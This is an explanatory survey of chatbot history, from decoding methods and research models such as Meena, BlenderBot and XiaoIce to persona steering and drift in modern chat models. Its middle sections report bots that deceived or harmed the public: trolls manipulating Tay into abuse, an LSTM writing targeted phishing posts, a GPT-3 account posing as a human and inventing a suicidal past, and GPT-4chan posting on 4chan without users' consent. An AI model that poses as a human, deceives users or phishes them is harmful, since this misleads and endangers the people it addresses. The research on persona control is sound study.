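Sampling tokens at random, which Li and colleagues had rejected in 2015, avoids these loops, but without restrictions it can pick unsuitable tokens. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of these, each with a tiny probability. If they add up to 5% at every step, the chance of avoiding them all in a 20-token reply is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the unicorn example, unrestricted sampling produced text in which the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

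### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Three methods make unsuitable tokens less likely:

- **Temperature** changes how strongly the model favours probable tokens. The program divides each token's score by the temperature T before converting the scores to probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 favours common tokens, while one above 1 gives rare tokens a better chance.
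- **Top-k sampling** keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from them.
- **Nucleus sampling**, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p. It then rescales and draws in the same way.

Suppose a model has written "For breakfast I had" and gives five possible next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The running total is 0.5 after the first word, 0.7 after the second and 0.85 after the third, so nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 keeps the first three words. Dividing their probabilities by 0.85 gives about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18.

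| Next word | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| eggs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| cereal | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.18 |
| fruit | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| soup | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling has an advantage over top-k sampling because the number of words it keeps varies. After "Good morning, how are", the model may give "you" a probability of 0.95, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps only that word. Top-k with k set to 40 would keep 39 others, most of them wrong. Hundreds of words could follow "My favourite film is", but top-k would still keep only 40.

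Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on the web texts. The last column in their results combines quality and variety by measuring how hard it is to tell the generated texts from human ones, using the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each text seemed.

| Text | Perplexity | Stuck in a loop | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.28% | – |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.7 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
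| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling performed best, though only slightly ahead of top-k with a very large k. The combined scores for these two methods should be treated with some caution. Both methods initially scored close to zero because they make most tokens impossible, so the researchers mixed in a little unrestricted sampling before scoring them again.

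In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Koller and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for discarding improbable tokens. They proved that removing every token below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token could really occur at that point in the text.

Sampling doesn't suit every task. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) recommends searching for the most probable output in translation and question answering, where the input largely determines the right answer. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) found that sampling produced poor text in such tasks and argued that it doesn't fix the fault in training. Casual conversation is more open-ended than translation, but a reply still has to fit the message.

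### Meena

Google's Meena sampled its replies but favoured probable ones. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues describe the model in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020). It was a transformer with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores. It could use up to seven earlier turns of a conversation. Social media already contained many automated posts, so the team removed messages from any account with "bot" in its username and messages that appeared more than 100 times.

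Meena's decoding method, sample-and-rank, draws 20 complete replies at random with a temperature of 0.88 and picks the most probable. For "Why do you like the ocean?", beam search produced "Why don't you like the ocean?" and several versions of "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Sample-and-rank produced a reply about loving the beach and open water. Replies picked from 20 samples scored about ten percentage points higher than single samples, but replies picked from 400 samples made less sense.

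The score was the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA), the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. Crowdworkers first decided whether a reply made sense in context, which ruled out contradictions and factual errors, and if it did, whether it was specific to that context. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis" but not a specific one, while a reply that mentions Roger Federer is both. A dummy bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" was sensible 70% of the time, more often than DialoGPT at 62%. None of its replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

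For the main comparison, people chatted freely with each bot for 14 to 28 turns.

| Speaker | Sensible | Specific | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% |
| Meena, full version | – | – | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | – | – | 72% |
| Mitsuku, a largely hand-written chatbot | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot | 45% | 17% | 31% |

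Meena's lead is large, but some of its rivals were at a disadvantage. The Google team had to write its own decoder for DialoGPT and couldn't use MMI, because Microsoft hadn't released the reverse network. XiaoIce's makers had designed it to keep users coming back over the long term, and most testers shared one account, which interfered with its memory of the user. The test also didn't measure whether a bot could pass as human, since people knew they were talking to a bot.

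Adiwardana and colleagues found that perplexity explained 93% of the variation in SSA across versions of Meena with the same decoding method. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2. They concluded that human-level SSA might be within reach if perplexity kept falling, although they didn't know whether the trend would continue. In the full version of Meena, changes other than lower perplexity also raised SSA. Switching the decoding from temperature 0.88 to top-k with k at 40 raised it from 72% to 74%, and a rule against repeating earlier turns helped raise it to 79%.

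Before that rule, about a third of conversations contained such repetition. In one of them, a user asked Meena whether it was lying, and it replied "I'd love to go to Japan too."

### BlenderBot

Facebook's researchers argued that a good chatbot needed suitable training conversations as well as size. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, built BlenderBot with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. They pre-trained the two larger versions on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, excluding known bots, and the smallest on a less filtered collection. They then fine-tuned all three on four much smaller datasets that crowdworkers had written:

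- ConvAI2's version of Persona-Chat, for personality
- Empathetic Dialogues, in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other responds with sympathy
- Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one person discusses a topic with the help of encyclopedia articles
- Blended Skill Talk, which combines all three skills

For Blended Skill Talk, one worker in each pair could use suggestions from three bots, each trained on a single skill. BlenderBot received a persona of two sentences, such as "I design video games for a living", and sometimes a topic. In conversations the bot held with itself, judges slightly preferred the version with a persona, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

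BlenderBot used beam search with a beam size of ten and two restrictions. It couldn't repeat any sequence of three tokens from the conversation, and it couldn't end a reply before 20 tokens. When judges compared self-chats with and without the minimum length, they preferred the longer replies 83% of the time. A minimum of five tokens made almost no difference, and 40 was no better than 20. With the 20-token minimum, BlenderBot's replies averaged 21 tokens, so they usually ended almost as soon as they could. Without a minimum they averaged 9.5 tokens, and people talking to each other averaged 18.

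In the final tests, judges saw two complete conversations and chose which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long time. For the comparison with Meena, they also chose which speaker sounded more human.

| BlenderBot version | Preferred to Meena | More human than Meena | Preferred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| The same, no minimum length | 50% | 46% | 21% |
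| The same, Reddit training only | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| The same, trained against overused phrases | 64% | 70% | 48% |
| 9.4 billion parameters | 67% | 66% | 45% |
| 90 million parameters | 61% | 59% | 42% |

The second and third rows show how much fine-tuning and the minimum length mattered. Raters preferred even the smallest version to Meena, which had almost 30 times as many parameters. The largest BlenderBot had lower perplexity than the middle one but was no more engaging, and the middle one won 56% of the time in a direct comparison. So the link Google had found within one family of models didn't hold generally.

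The 49% result is less impressive than it looks. Judges were asked whom they would like to talk to, not which speaker was the bot. The conversations were only 14 turns long and began with "Hi!", so they rarely went beyond hobbies and pets. Roller and colleagues rejected the idea that they had nearly solved conversation. The comparison with Meena was imperfect because Google had withheld some of Meena's toxic conversations and Google's testers knew which bot they were talking to.

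### Beam search or sampling

Holtzman and colleagues had called maximising probability inappropriate for open-ended text, and Adiwardana and colleagues had found that beam search produced dull responses. BlenderBot's results contradicted them. In self-chats, judges split evenly between its restricted beam search and top-k sampling, and they chose sample-and-rank over the beam search 52% of the time. Neither comparison showed a significant difference, though with about 140 judgements each, the tests could have missed a modest one.

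The findings conflict less than the conclusions do. BlenderBot's restrictions prevented the short replies and loops that beam search tends to produce, and a 20-token reply offers fewer chances for error than a 200-token web text. As the table shows, beam search lost most of its appeal without the minimum length.

The restrictions also left BlenderBot overusing certain phrases, which these tests could hardly detect because each judge saw only one of its conversations at a time. Over 100 conversations, it used "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 times in the same number of human messages. It used "have any hobbies" 34 times, while people never did. The repetition would be easier to notice on a social media account whose replies anyone could scroll through, as with the scripted bots of 2010. Roller and colleagues reduced the overuse with unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability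 of unwanted tokens. In comparisons with Meena, that version seemed more human than the standard one but less engaging.

### What the models still got wrong

BlenderBot still contradicted itself and lost track of what people had told it. A user might mention having a dog, and later BlenderBot would ask what pets they had. Often the earlier message was still in its input, and the model had failed to infer that the dog was a pet. In other cases the information was gone, because BlenderBot could use only the last 128 tokens and kept nothing from previous conversations. It also tended to claim the same pets and favourite bands as the user, and its two-sentence persona covered too little to prevent this.

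BlenderBot's invented facts sounded as fluent as its correct ones. When asked about the AI researcher Wojciech Zaremba, it described an Italian footballer. A version that looked up Wikipedia got this right, but judges found it less engaging than the ordinary model. Small talk rarely required much knowledge, and the Wikipedia version sometimes brought in facts where they weren't needed.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, argued that overall ratings and side-by-side comparisons were poor ways to find such faults. They had people mark each reply for specific behaviours, such as contradicting the user or getting a fact wrong. Their pilot also showed the limits of testing single replies. Two systems that could produce reasonable individual replies scored only 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5 in 30-turn conversations, while two later versions of BlenderBot scored 4.1 and 3.8.

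Later chat models have outscored all three systems. Google's next dialogue model, LaMDA, had 137 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 40 times as many words as Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found in *LaMDA* that SSA no longer captured what made one reply better than another. The reply "You can throw a ball by first picking it up and then throwing it" is sensible and specific but useless, so they added a score for interestingness. Making the model larger improved its conversation more than its factual accuracy, which they raised by training it to consult outside sources.

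Invented facts remained a problem in early chat models. In a small study for *WikiChat* (2023), 40 people discussed a recent topic with either GPT-4 alone or a system that combined GPT-4 with Wikipedia. GPT-4 alone was factually accurate 42.9% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the combined system. Users' ratings were much closer, at 3.4 and 3.8 out of 5.

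## Neural bots on social platforms, 2016 to 2022

Most research models from 2015 to 2021 talked only to hired testers, but during those years a few machine-learning systems wrote to the public from social media accounts. Microsoft openly presented XiaoIce and Tay as bots. Later accounts on Reddit and 4chan posed as people, and readers tended to notice how fast the accounts posted before they were sure that a machine had written the text.

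### XiaoIce

Microsoft launched XiaoIce ("Little Ice") in China in May 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes it as the first widely deployed social chatbot. Within 72 hours of the launch, people had added it to 1.5 million group chats, and by July 2018 it had 660 million subscribers on more than 40 platforms, including Weibo, WeChat and Facebook Messenger.

On WeChat in China, XiaoIce's persona was a sympathetic, witty 18-year-old girl. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) explains that Microsoft had looked through the conversations of millions of users for people who didn't swear, bully or make inappropriate requests. Most of them were young women, so the designers made XiaoIce a young woman too.

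Before answering a message, the system replaces pronouns with names, so that "I don't like him" becomes "I don't like Ashin" if the conversation is about the singer Ashin. It then collects candidate replies:

- up to 400 from a database of recorded exchanges
- up to 20 from a neural network, using beam search
- up to 400 sentences from lectures and news articles on the same topic or a related one, such as the Great Wall for a question about Beijing

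A ranking program scores the candidate replies on how well they fit the message, the conversation so far and the persona, and the system picks one at random from those above a set score. If none score high enough, it uses a prepared line such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?", which Zhou and colleagues preferred to "I don't know".

The neural network resembles the Speaker-Addressee Model of Jiwei Li and colleagues, which fed the decoder a mixture of two people's vectors. XiaoIce's version builds both vectors from readable profiles, with entries for age, gender, interests and current mood:

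v = σ(W₁ × user's profile + W₂ × XiaoIce's profile)

XiaoIce's age is therefore part of the input for every reply. In the paper's example, XiaoIce says it is 18 however the user words the question. When asked whether it was also 18 last year, it replies that it made a wish to stay 18 forever. Zhou and colleagues don't measure XiaoIce's overall consistency. Their figures for the benefit of a persona come from Jiwei Li and colleagues' results on television scripts.

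They did test the mix of retrieval and generation. Judges rated each reply from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to keep it going).

| Source of replies | Average rating | Rated 0 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of exchanges | 0.87 | 35.0% | 22.1% |
| Neural network | 0.40 | 66.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 1.09 | 23.1% | 32.3% |

Two thirds of the network's own replies got the lowest rating, but it could respond to topics that the database didn't cover. But by 2018, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

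Microsoft mainly measured success by the average number of conversation turns per session over one to six months. The long period matters because a bland question such as "what do you mean?" can prolong one chat but discourage people from starting another.

| Launched | Turns per session | Users | Some of the new features |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million | Replies from a database |
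| July 2014 | 7 | 5 million | Answers from the Bing search engine |
| August 2015 | 19 | 20 million | Images and voice |
| August 2016 | 23 | 150 million | Specialised chat about music and films |
| August 2017 | 23 | 500 million | Neural network, two-way voice calls |
| July 2018 | 23 | 660 million | Models of the user's feelings |

XiaoIce already averaged 23 turns per session a year before it had a neural network, and the average then stayed the same. The network may still have helped. In a two-week live test, adding the network along with the lecture and news sentences lengthened ordinary chat by 0.5 turns, and Zhou and colleagues point out that practical features, such as controlling household devices, tend to shorten sessions.

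"The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot" also compares XiaoIce's 23 turns with 9 for conversations between people, a figure from the researchers' own user study. The higher number doesn't mean that XiaoIce converses better than people. XiaoIce came last in Google's later comparison with Meena, although the test put it at a disadvantage.

Even so, many users were attached to it. They turned to it after a break-up or the loss of a job and often told it "I love you", according to a New York Times report quoted by Santa Clara University. One text conversation ran to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. Microsoft limited sessions to 30 minutes to make people take breaks.

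### Tay

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing team launched Tay, a bot with the persona of a teenager, on Wednesday 23 March 2016, and it lasted less than a day. According to its website, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* describes how trolls on Twitter soon had it posting racist and sexist abuse, and Motherboard reported that it also posted Holocaust denial. By Friday the company was apologising for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

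In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the head of research, Peter Lee, blamed Tay's abusive posts on a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a weakness the company had overlooked. He didn't say what the weakness was. Microsoft published little about the model, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was just repeating.

Lee mentioned that XiaoIce had had no such trouble in China. Motherboard took this as a sign that Microsoft had failed to consider how much abuse there was on Twitter. XiaoIce also reused its conversations with users, but at least by 2018, Microsoft was filtering out inappropriate exchanges and those that didn't suit the persona before adding the rest to the database. Lee said that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate "malicious intent".

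### Phishing posts on Twitter

Phishing means tricking people into giving away private information, often by getting them to click on a link. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) describes SNAP_R, a research tool first presented in 2016 that used an LSTM to write phishing posts. Each post was addressed to a particular Twitter user and was about a subject from that user's tweets. The links in the experiment led harmlessly to Google.

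The researchers sent 90 posts and estimated a click rate of between 30% and 66%. The range is wide because security programs that scan links had visited every link. About 30% of the visits clearly came through Twitter's website or app, and another 36% came from countries where such programs were unlikely to be running. Earlier large-scale phishing campaigns had achieved click rates of 5% to 14%.

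Seymour and Tully also compared the tool with a person over two hours. The tool reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks, while the person reached 129 and got at most 49. They concluded that the tool had outperformed the human. It did get more clicks in total, but the person did slightly better per message, at 38% against 34%, so the tool's advantage was speed. Its writing didn't have to be very good, since people on social media readily accept broken English and a click is much easier to get than a conversation.

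### A forecast, and the bots of the time

Adams (*AI-Powered Social Bots*, 2017) thought most well-known bots were "far from deceiving serious interrogators". Eugene Goostman, for example, had won a 2014 contest at the University of Reading by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, but failed to impress once the public could question it. Adams saw no evidence that influence campaigns were using the latest machine learning. In India, thousands of accounts that followed Narendra Modi had posted the same sentence about him at regular intervals, 24 hours a day, and the local press soon spotted the pattern.

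Adams expected much better bots soon. Neural networks were learning to write text, copy voices and generate pictures, and Adams thought it was "a matter of time" before someone combined these abilities in a single persona. Only storage and computing power would then limit the number of such bots. The paper is a short overview with no original experiments, so the forecast was based on the pace of research.

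Election studies from these years mostly describe simple bots. USC Viterbi reported that in the five weeks to 21 October 2016, bots produced 3.8 million of 20 million tweets about the US presidential election, or 19%, and made up 400,000 of the 2.8 million accounts. *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) explains that the researchers ran a bot detector on only the 50,000 most active accounts, about 2% of the total, and extrapolated the rest, so the totals are uncertain. A newer estimate by Ng and Carley, cited in *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026), also attributes about 20% of the conversation about global events to bots.

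The election bots mostly passed on other people's messages. *#DebateNight* (Rizoiu, Graham and colleagues, 2018) studied 1.5 million Twitter users during the first presidential debate of 2016 and found that bots retweeted more than people and set off more chains of retweets. *Down the bot hole* (2020) found that bots also sent a disproportionate number of retweets before the 2018 midterm elections, although more of them began to post original content as the vote approached. A third of the retweets by humans shared a bot's post. The bots' original posts did not necessarily come from a neural network, since people can write posts for bots.

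### The GPT-3 account on Reddit

In autumn 2020, an account called thegentlemetre answered questions for more than a week on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with over 30 million users. GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, generated the replies. Few people had direct access to GPT-3 at the time, but the account's operator automated Philosopher AI, an app that ran on the model.

The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported that the bot posted once per minute. At that rate, it would have made about 10,000 posts in a week of nonstop posting, but the news reports describe hundreds, so the account probably posted in bursts.

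The account's most popular contribution was a story about a colony of people living in elevator shafts. When someone asked for advice from users who had once been suicidal, it wrote that it had often felt like killing itself and that its parents and teachers had kept it alive. The reply got 157 upvotes and several heartfelt answers. Some of its other replies were strange. When asked about keeping up with the Joneses, it wrote, "There is no such thing as Jones, there are only humans." Gizmodo found many threads in which users had called the account a bot.

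A Reddit user finally led to the bot's exposure by asking how anyone could write such long posts so quickly, some of them within a minute of the question they answered. Philip Winston, a software engineer, looked into it and found the writing convincing, although no human could have produced it at that pace. "The quality was incredibly good," he wrote in a blog post quoted in The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*.

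The text helped to identify the software as Philosopher AI. Many replies were six paragraphs long, the most that the app would produce, and one still had the label "Phil. AI:" in it. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that it was the source and cut off the account's access. A couple of days later the account posted two single-sentence replies, and Gizmodo suspected that its owner had started typing them by hand.

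### GPT-4chan

The AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher built GPT-4chan from GPT-J, a freely available language model. He fine-tuned it on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan that is notorious for racism and far-right extremism. In 2022, he let it post on /pol/. Kilcher was pleased with how well it matched the board's tone and called it "good, in a terrible sense".

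The board showed a flag beside each post, and the bot's posts had the flag of the Seychelles. Within 48 hours many users had decided that it was a bot, though others suspected government agents, and Kilcher switched it off. Andrey Kurenkov recounts in The Gradient (2022) that its posting frequency across the whole board revealed it as a bot. According to The Next Web, the biggest clue was its many blank replies. People on the board sometimes post without text too, but they usually attach a picture, which the bot couldn't do.

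Kilcher said the bot made "somewhat incoherent statements" about itself, much as the sequence-to-sequence models of 2015 had done.

On the second of those two days, nine more of Kilcher's bots posted alongside the first. Together they wrote about 15,000 posts, more than a tenth of the board's traffic that day, and Kilcher said that most users never noticed the other nine. He is the only source for that claim, but it is plausible because readers of an anonymous board can't look up a poster's other posts. *Automated Trolling*, a case study of the episode, also found that anonymity made the bots harder to identify. Kilcher adjusted the bots and ran them for one more day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts.

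Some researchers supported training a model on 4chan, for instance to study hate speech. Most of the anger was about the deployment. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, accused Kilcher of performing "human experiments without informing users, without consent or oversight", Fortune (2022) reported. Kilcher called it a prank and argued that bots and foul language were normal on /pol/ and that nobody had shown him any concrete harm. An absence of harm would not answer the objection that users hadn't consented. Kurenkov thought the bots had reinforced the board's views at least a little, though this would be very hard to measure.

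Kilcher had also put the trained model on Hugging Face's website for anyone to download. He said that existing models could do the same damage and that he hadn't released the bots' code. Kurenkov answered that Kilcher had still done several steps of the work for anyone who wanted to automate hate speech, and could have asked researchers to apply for the model by email, as he did for the records of the bots' conversations. But Kilcher had consulted Hugging Face beforehand, and the company then had no way to restrict access.

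He also claimed, based on a standard test, that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3. Kurenkov pointed out that both models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part, so fine-tuning may simply have made GPT-4chan's answers more random.

Hugging Face first limited access to the model and then disabled it, after more than 1,400 downloads. By then others had posted copies elsewhere. Later in June, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement by Percy Liang and Rob Reich that condemned the deployment.

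## How chat models hold a persona, 2022 to 2026

The persona models of 2018 to 2020 learned to use a profile by training on thousands of conversations that crowdworkers had written for that purpose. Chat models, which became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022, can play a character from a description alone. If the input begins with "You are a retired teacher who keeps bees", the model answers as the teacher. This description, called a persona prompt, usually goes in the system prompt, a block of text placed before the first message.

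Instruction training made it possible to give a chat model a persona simply by asking it to play one. A model trained only to predict text can already continue the lines of many kinds of character. Developers then train it on sample conversations in which an assistant carries out requests, and on people's ratings of its replies, until it can follow instructions that weren't among the examples, such as a request to play a beekeeper. But the same training also gives the model a default character, the helpful AI assistant, and a model playing an assigned persona tends to return gradually to that default.

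### Prompts, fine-tuning and activations

The simplest way to set a persona is to put all the information about it in the prompt. *TwinVoice* (2025) tests how well models can imitate particular people by giving them a social media user's posting history and a new message to answer as that user. If the history is too long, a separate program can store it and insert only the relevant passages, as Wellyanto and colleagues' system did with one man's chat archive. This method needs a description or samples of the person's writing, but no training, and it works with any chat model.

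Fine-tuning needs more text. It also needs either a model that anyone can download or a company that fine-tunes its own models for customers. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) reports fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on transcripts of a person's speech, with added markers for timing and rhythm. Other projects pool many people's answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes two models fine-tuned on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. The models matched the spread of human answers in new studies 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o, but a model that matches a population's answers can still be wrong about an individual's.

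For individuals, the evidence is mixed. Wellyanto and colleagues cite one study in which fine-tuning beat prompting, and another, the *Individual Turing Test*, in which fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better but retrieving stored messages worked better for opinions and preferences. This split is plausible because a person's style appears in everything they write, while an opinion may appear in only one message.

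Researchers can also change a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token as it reads and writes. Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, do this for one trait at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the procedure starts from a plain description of a trait. The model produces some answers that show the trait and others that don't, and a program averages the activations for each group and subtracts:

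persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. A program can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the activations already point in the vector's direction. The method doesn't need anything written by the person, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually give to customers. A vector for a trait such as sarcasm contains no biographical facts, so a prompt still has to supply them.

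### The default assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used similar methods to locate the default assistant among the characters a model can play. They had three downloadable models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a line from reviewers and consultants to bards and ghosts, and this line was very similar in all three models. The default assistant lay close to the reviewers. They defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activation minus the average over the other roles.

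Moving the activations along this axis weakened the model's default persona but did not select a specific replacement. When a prompt cast Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen. Steering it away from the assistant persona changed the answer to Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With further steering, it called itself C-17 and said that it prayed to the god of the code.

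Part of the assistant's character predates instruction training. Lu and colleagues also steered two models that had only been trained to predict text. When these models were steered towards the assistant end, their output more often described the speaker as a therapist or consultant and less often mentioned a religious purpose. Instruction training seems to have built the assistant partly from helpful people in the original training text.

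### Persona drift

In early 2024, Li, Liu and colleagues measured how quickly a chat model stops following its system prompt (*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*). They had two copies of the same model, each with its own prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might require French and the other a joyful tone. The researchers then went back and replaced the partner's message in each round with a test question, and a short program scored the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French. Their 100 prompts also covered characters, facts to remember and answer formats.

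In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the model gradually stopped following its own prompt. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, although it had seen only the partner's messages. A bot told to write in French could therefore stop doing so and adopt the cheerful tone its partner had been told to use.

The team suspected that the model's attention to the prompt was falling. In a smaller LLaMA model, they tracked the share of attention that went to the prompt's tokens. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a message, then dropped sharply between turns. If the growing amount of text were the only cause, the share should have fallen smoothly. The result shows that lower attention and drift occur together, but not that one causes the other.

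As a remedy, Kenneth Li and colleagues raised the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and reduced the rest to match. With k at 0.5, a share of 0.10 becomes about 0.32. The model then kept to its prompt better, but stronger settings lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. When the two methods lowered that score by similar amounts, changing the attention worked better than repeating the system prompt during the conversation in early rounds, but worse in later ones.

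Newer models accept far longer inputs but still drift from their personas. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. Another AI model rated the replies for style, knowledge of the character and staying in character.

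All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and they fell further with ordinary requests. The replies increasingly resembled those of the same model without a persona. No dialogue filled more than three quarters of the context window, so the models hadn't run out of space. Even at the start, models with a persona followed general instructions less well than models without one. The test was much harder than normal use, because its dialogues were longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats. Most exchanges on social media are shorter still, so an account that answers strangers once or twice would show little of this drift.

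How well a model holds its persona depends on the subject of the conversation as well as its length. Lu and colleagues had AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The default assistant stayed close to its usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user described emotional troubles or pressed it about its own nature. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. This kind of drift seems to be more a reaction to the latest message than a gradual change over the conversation.

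Lu and colleagues kept the assistant in place by setting a minimum position on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the activation, v is the axis (with length 1), h·v is the current position, and τ (tau) is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the min term equals −2, so the program adds 2v and the position rises to 5. A position of 7 stays the same. On prompts that assigned a harmful character, this method reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. It keeps the model in the developer's character, so it would tend to hinder anyone who wanted the model to play a different one.

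### Training a model to stay in character

Researchers who use chat models to simulate people have a practical reason to want stable characters. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, found that simulated patients with depression often seemed cured after a few turns. They had a second model judge consistency in three ways:

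- **Prompt-to-line** consistency is the share of lines that agree with the persona description.
- **Line-to-line** consistency is the share of lines that contradict none of the speaker's earlier lines.
- **Question-and-answer** consistency compares answers about the character based on the conversation so far with answers based on the description.

In casual conversation, Llama 3.1 8B's lines rarely contradicted each other (0.99 for line-to-line consistency) but often contradicted its assigned persona (0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency).

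Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and is trained to produce the well-rewarded ones more often. The model wrote whole conversations, and the judge rewarded lines that agreed with the description. Prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% for casual conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. If the first gain started from 0.62, the new score was about 0.98. Consistency also stayed high in longer conversations of up to 60 turns. The researchers acknowledged that real people change their minds and that their method may penalise a character for doing so.

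A consistent character can still be a poor conversation partner. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this model and seven other systems with interrogation-style interviews. An AI interviewer asked each character 10 basic questions and 40 follow-ups that built on earlier answers. It checked names and places on the web, then repeated the basic questions. Ten characters from each system and 63 real people took part. The combined score below is low if either of the other two scores is low.

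| Speaker | Free of contradictions | Gives a real answer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Nemotron Personas, prompted | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Human Simulacra, prompted | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Character.ai, a commercial service | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Abdulhai and colleagues' model, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter, fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

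Abdulhai and colleagues' model had few contradictions partly because it rarely gave a relevant answer. Kim and colleagues point out that the best systems used prompts and the two worst were fine-tuned. But this is weak evidence against fine-tuning, because all the prompted systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Some contradictions appeared only when the evaluator combined several answers. One character named a spouse, said the spouse had died in 2004, and later said the marriage certificate was dated 2018. The 2018 contradiction check, which compared statements two at a time, would have missed this.

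Kim and colleagues asked the prompted characters the basic questions again in a new conversation, and the answers matched 79% to 92% of the time, depending on the system. Even a detailed persona prompt leaves gaps, which a model may fill differently each time.

### Writing like a particular person

A model that poses as a real person also has to match that person's style, and most of the models Gupta and Ishihara tested on Amazon reviews fell short. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) similarly found that models given only a few samples of an everyday author's writing often fell back on a generic style.

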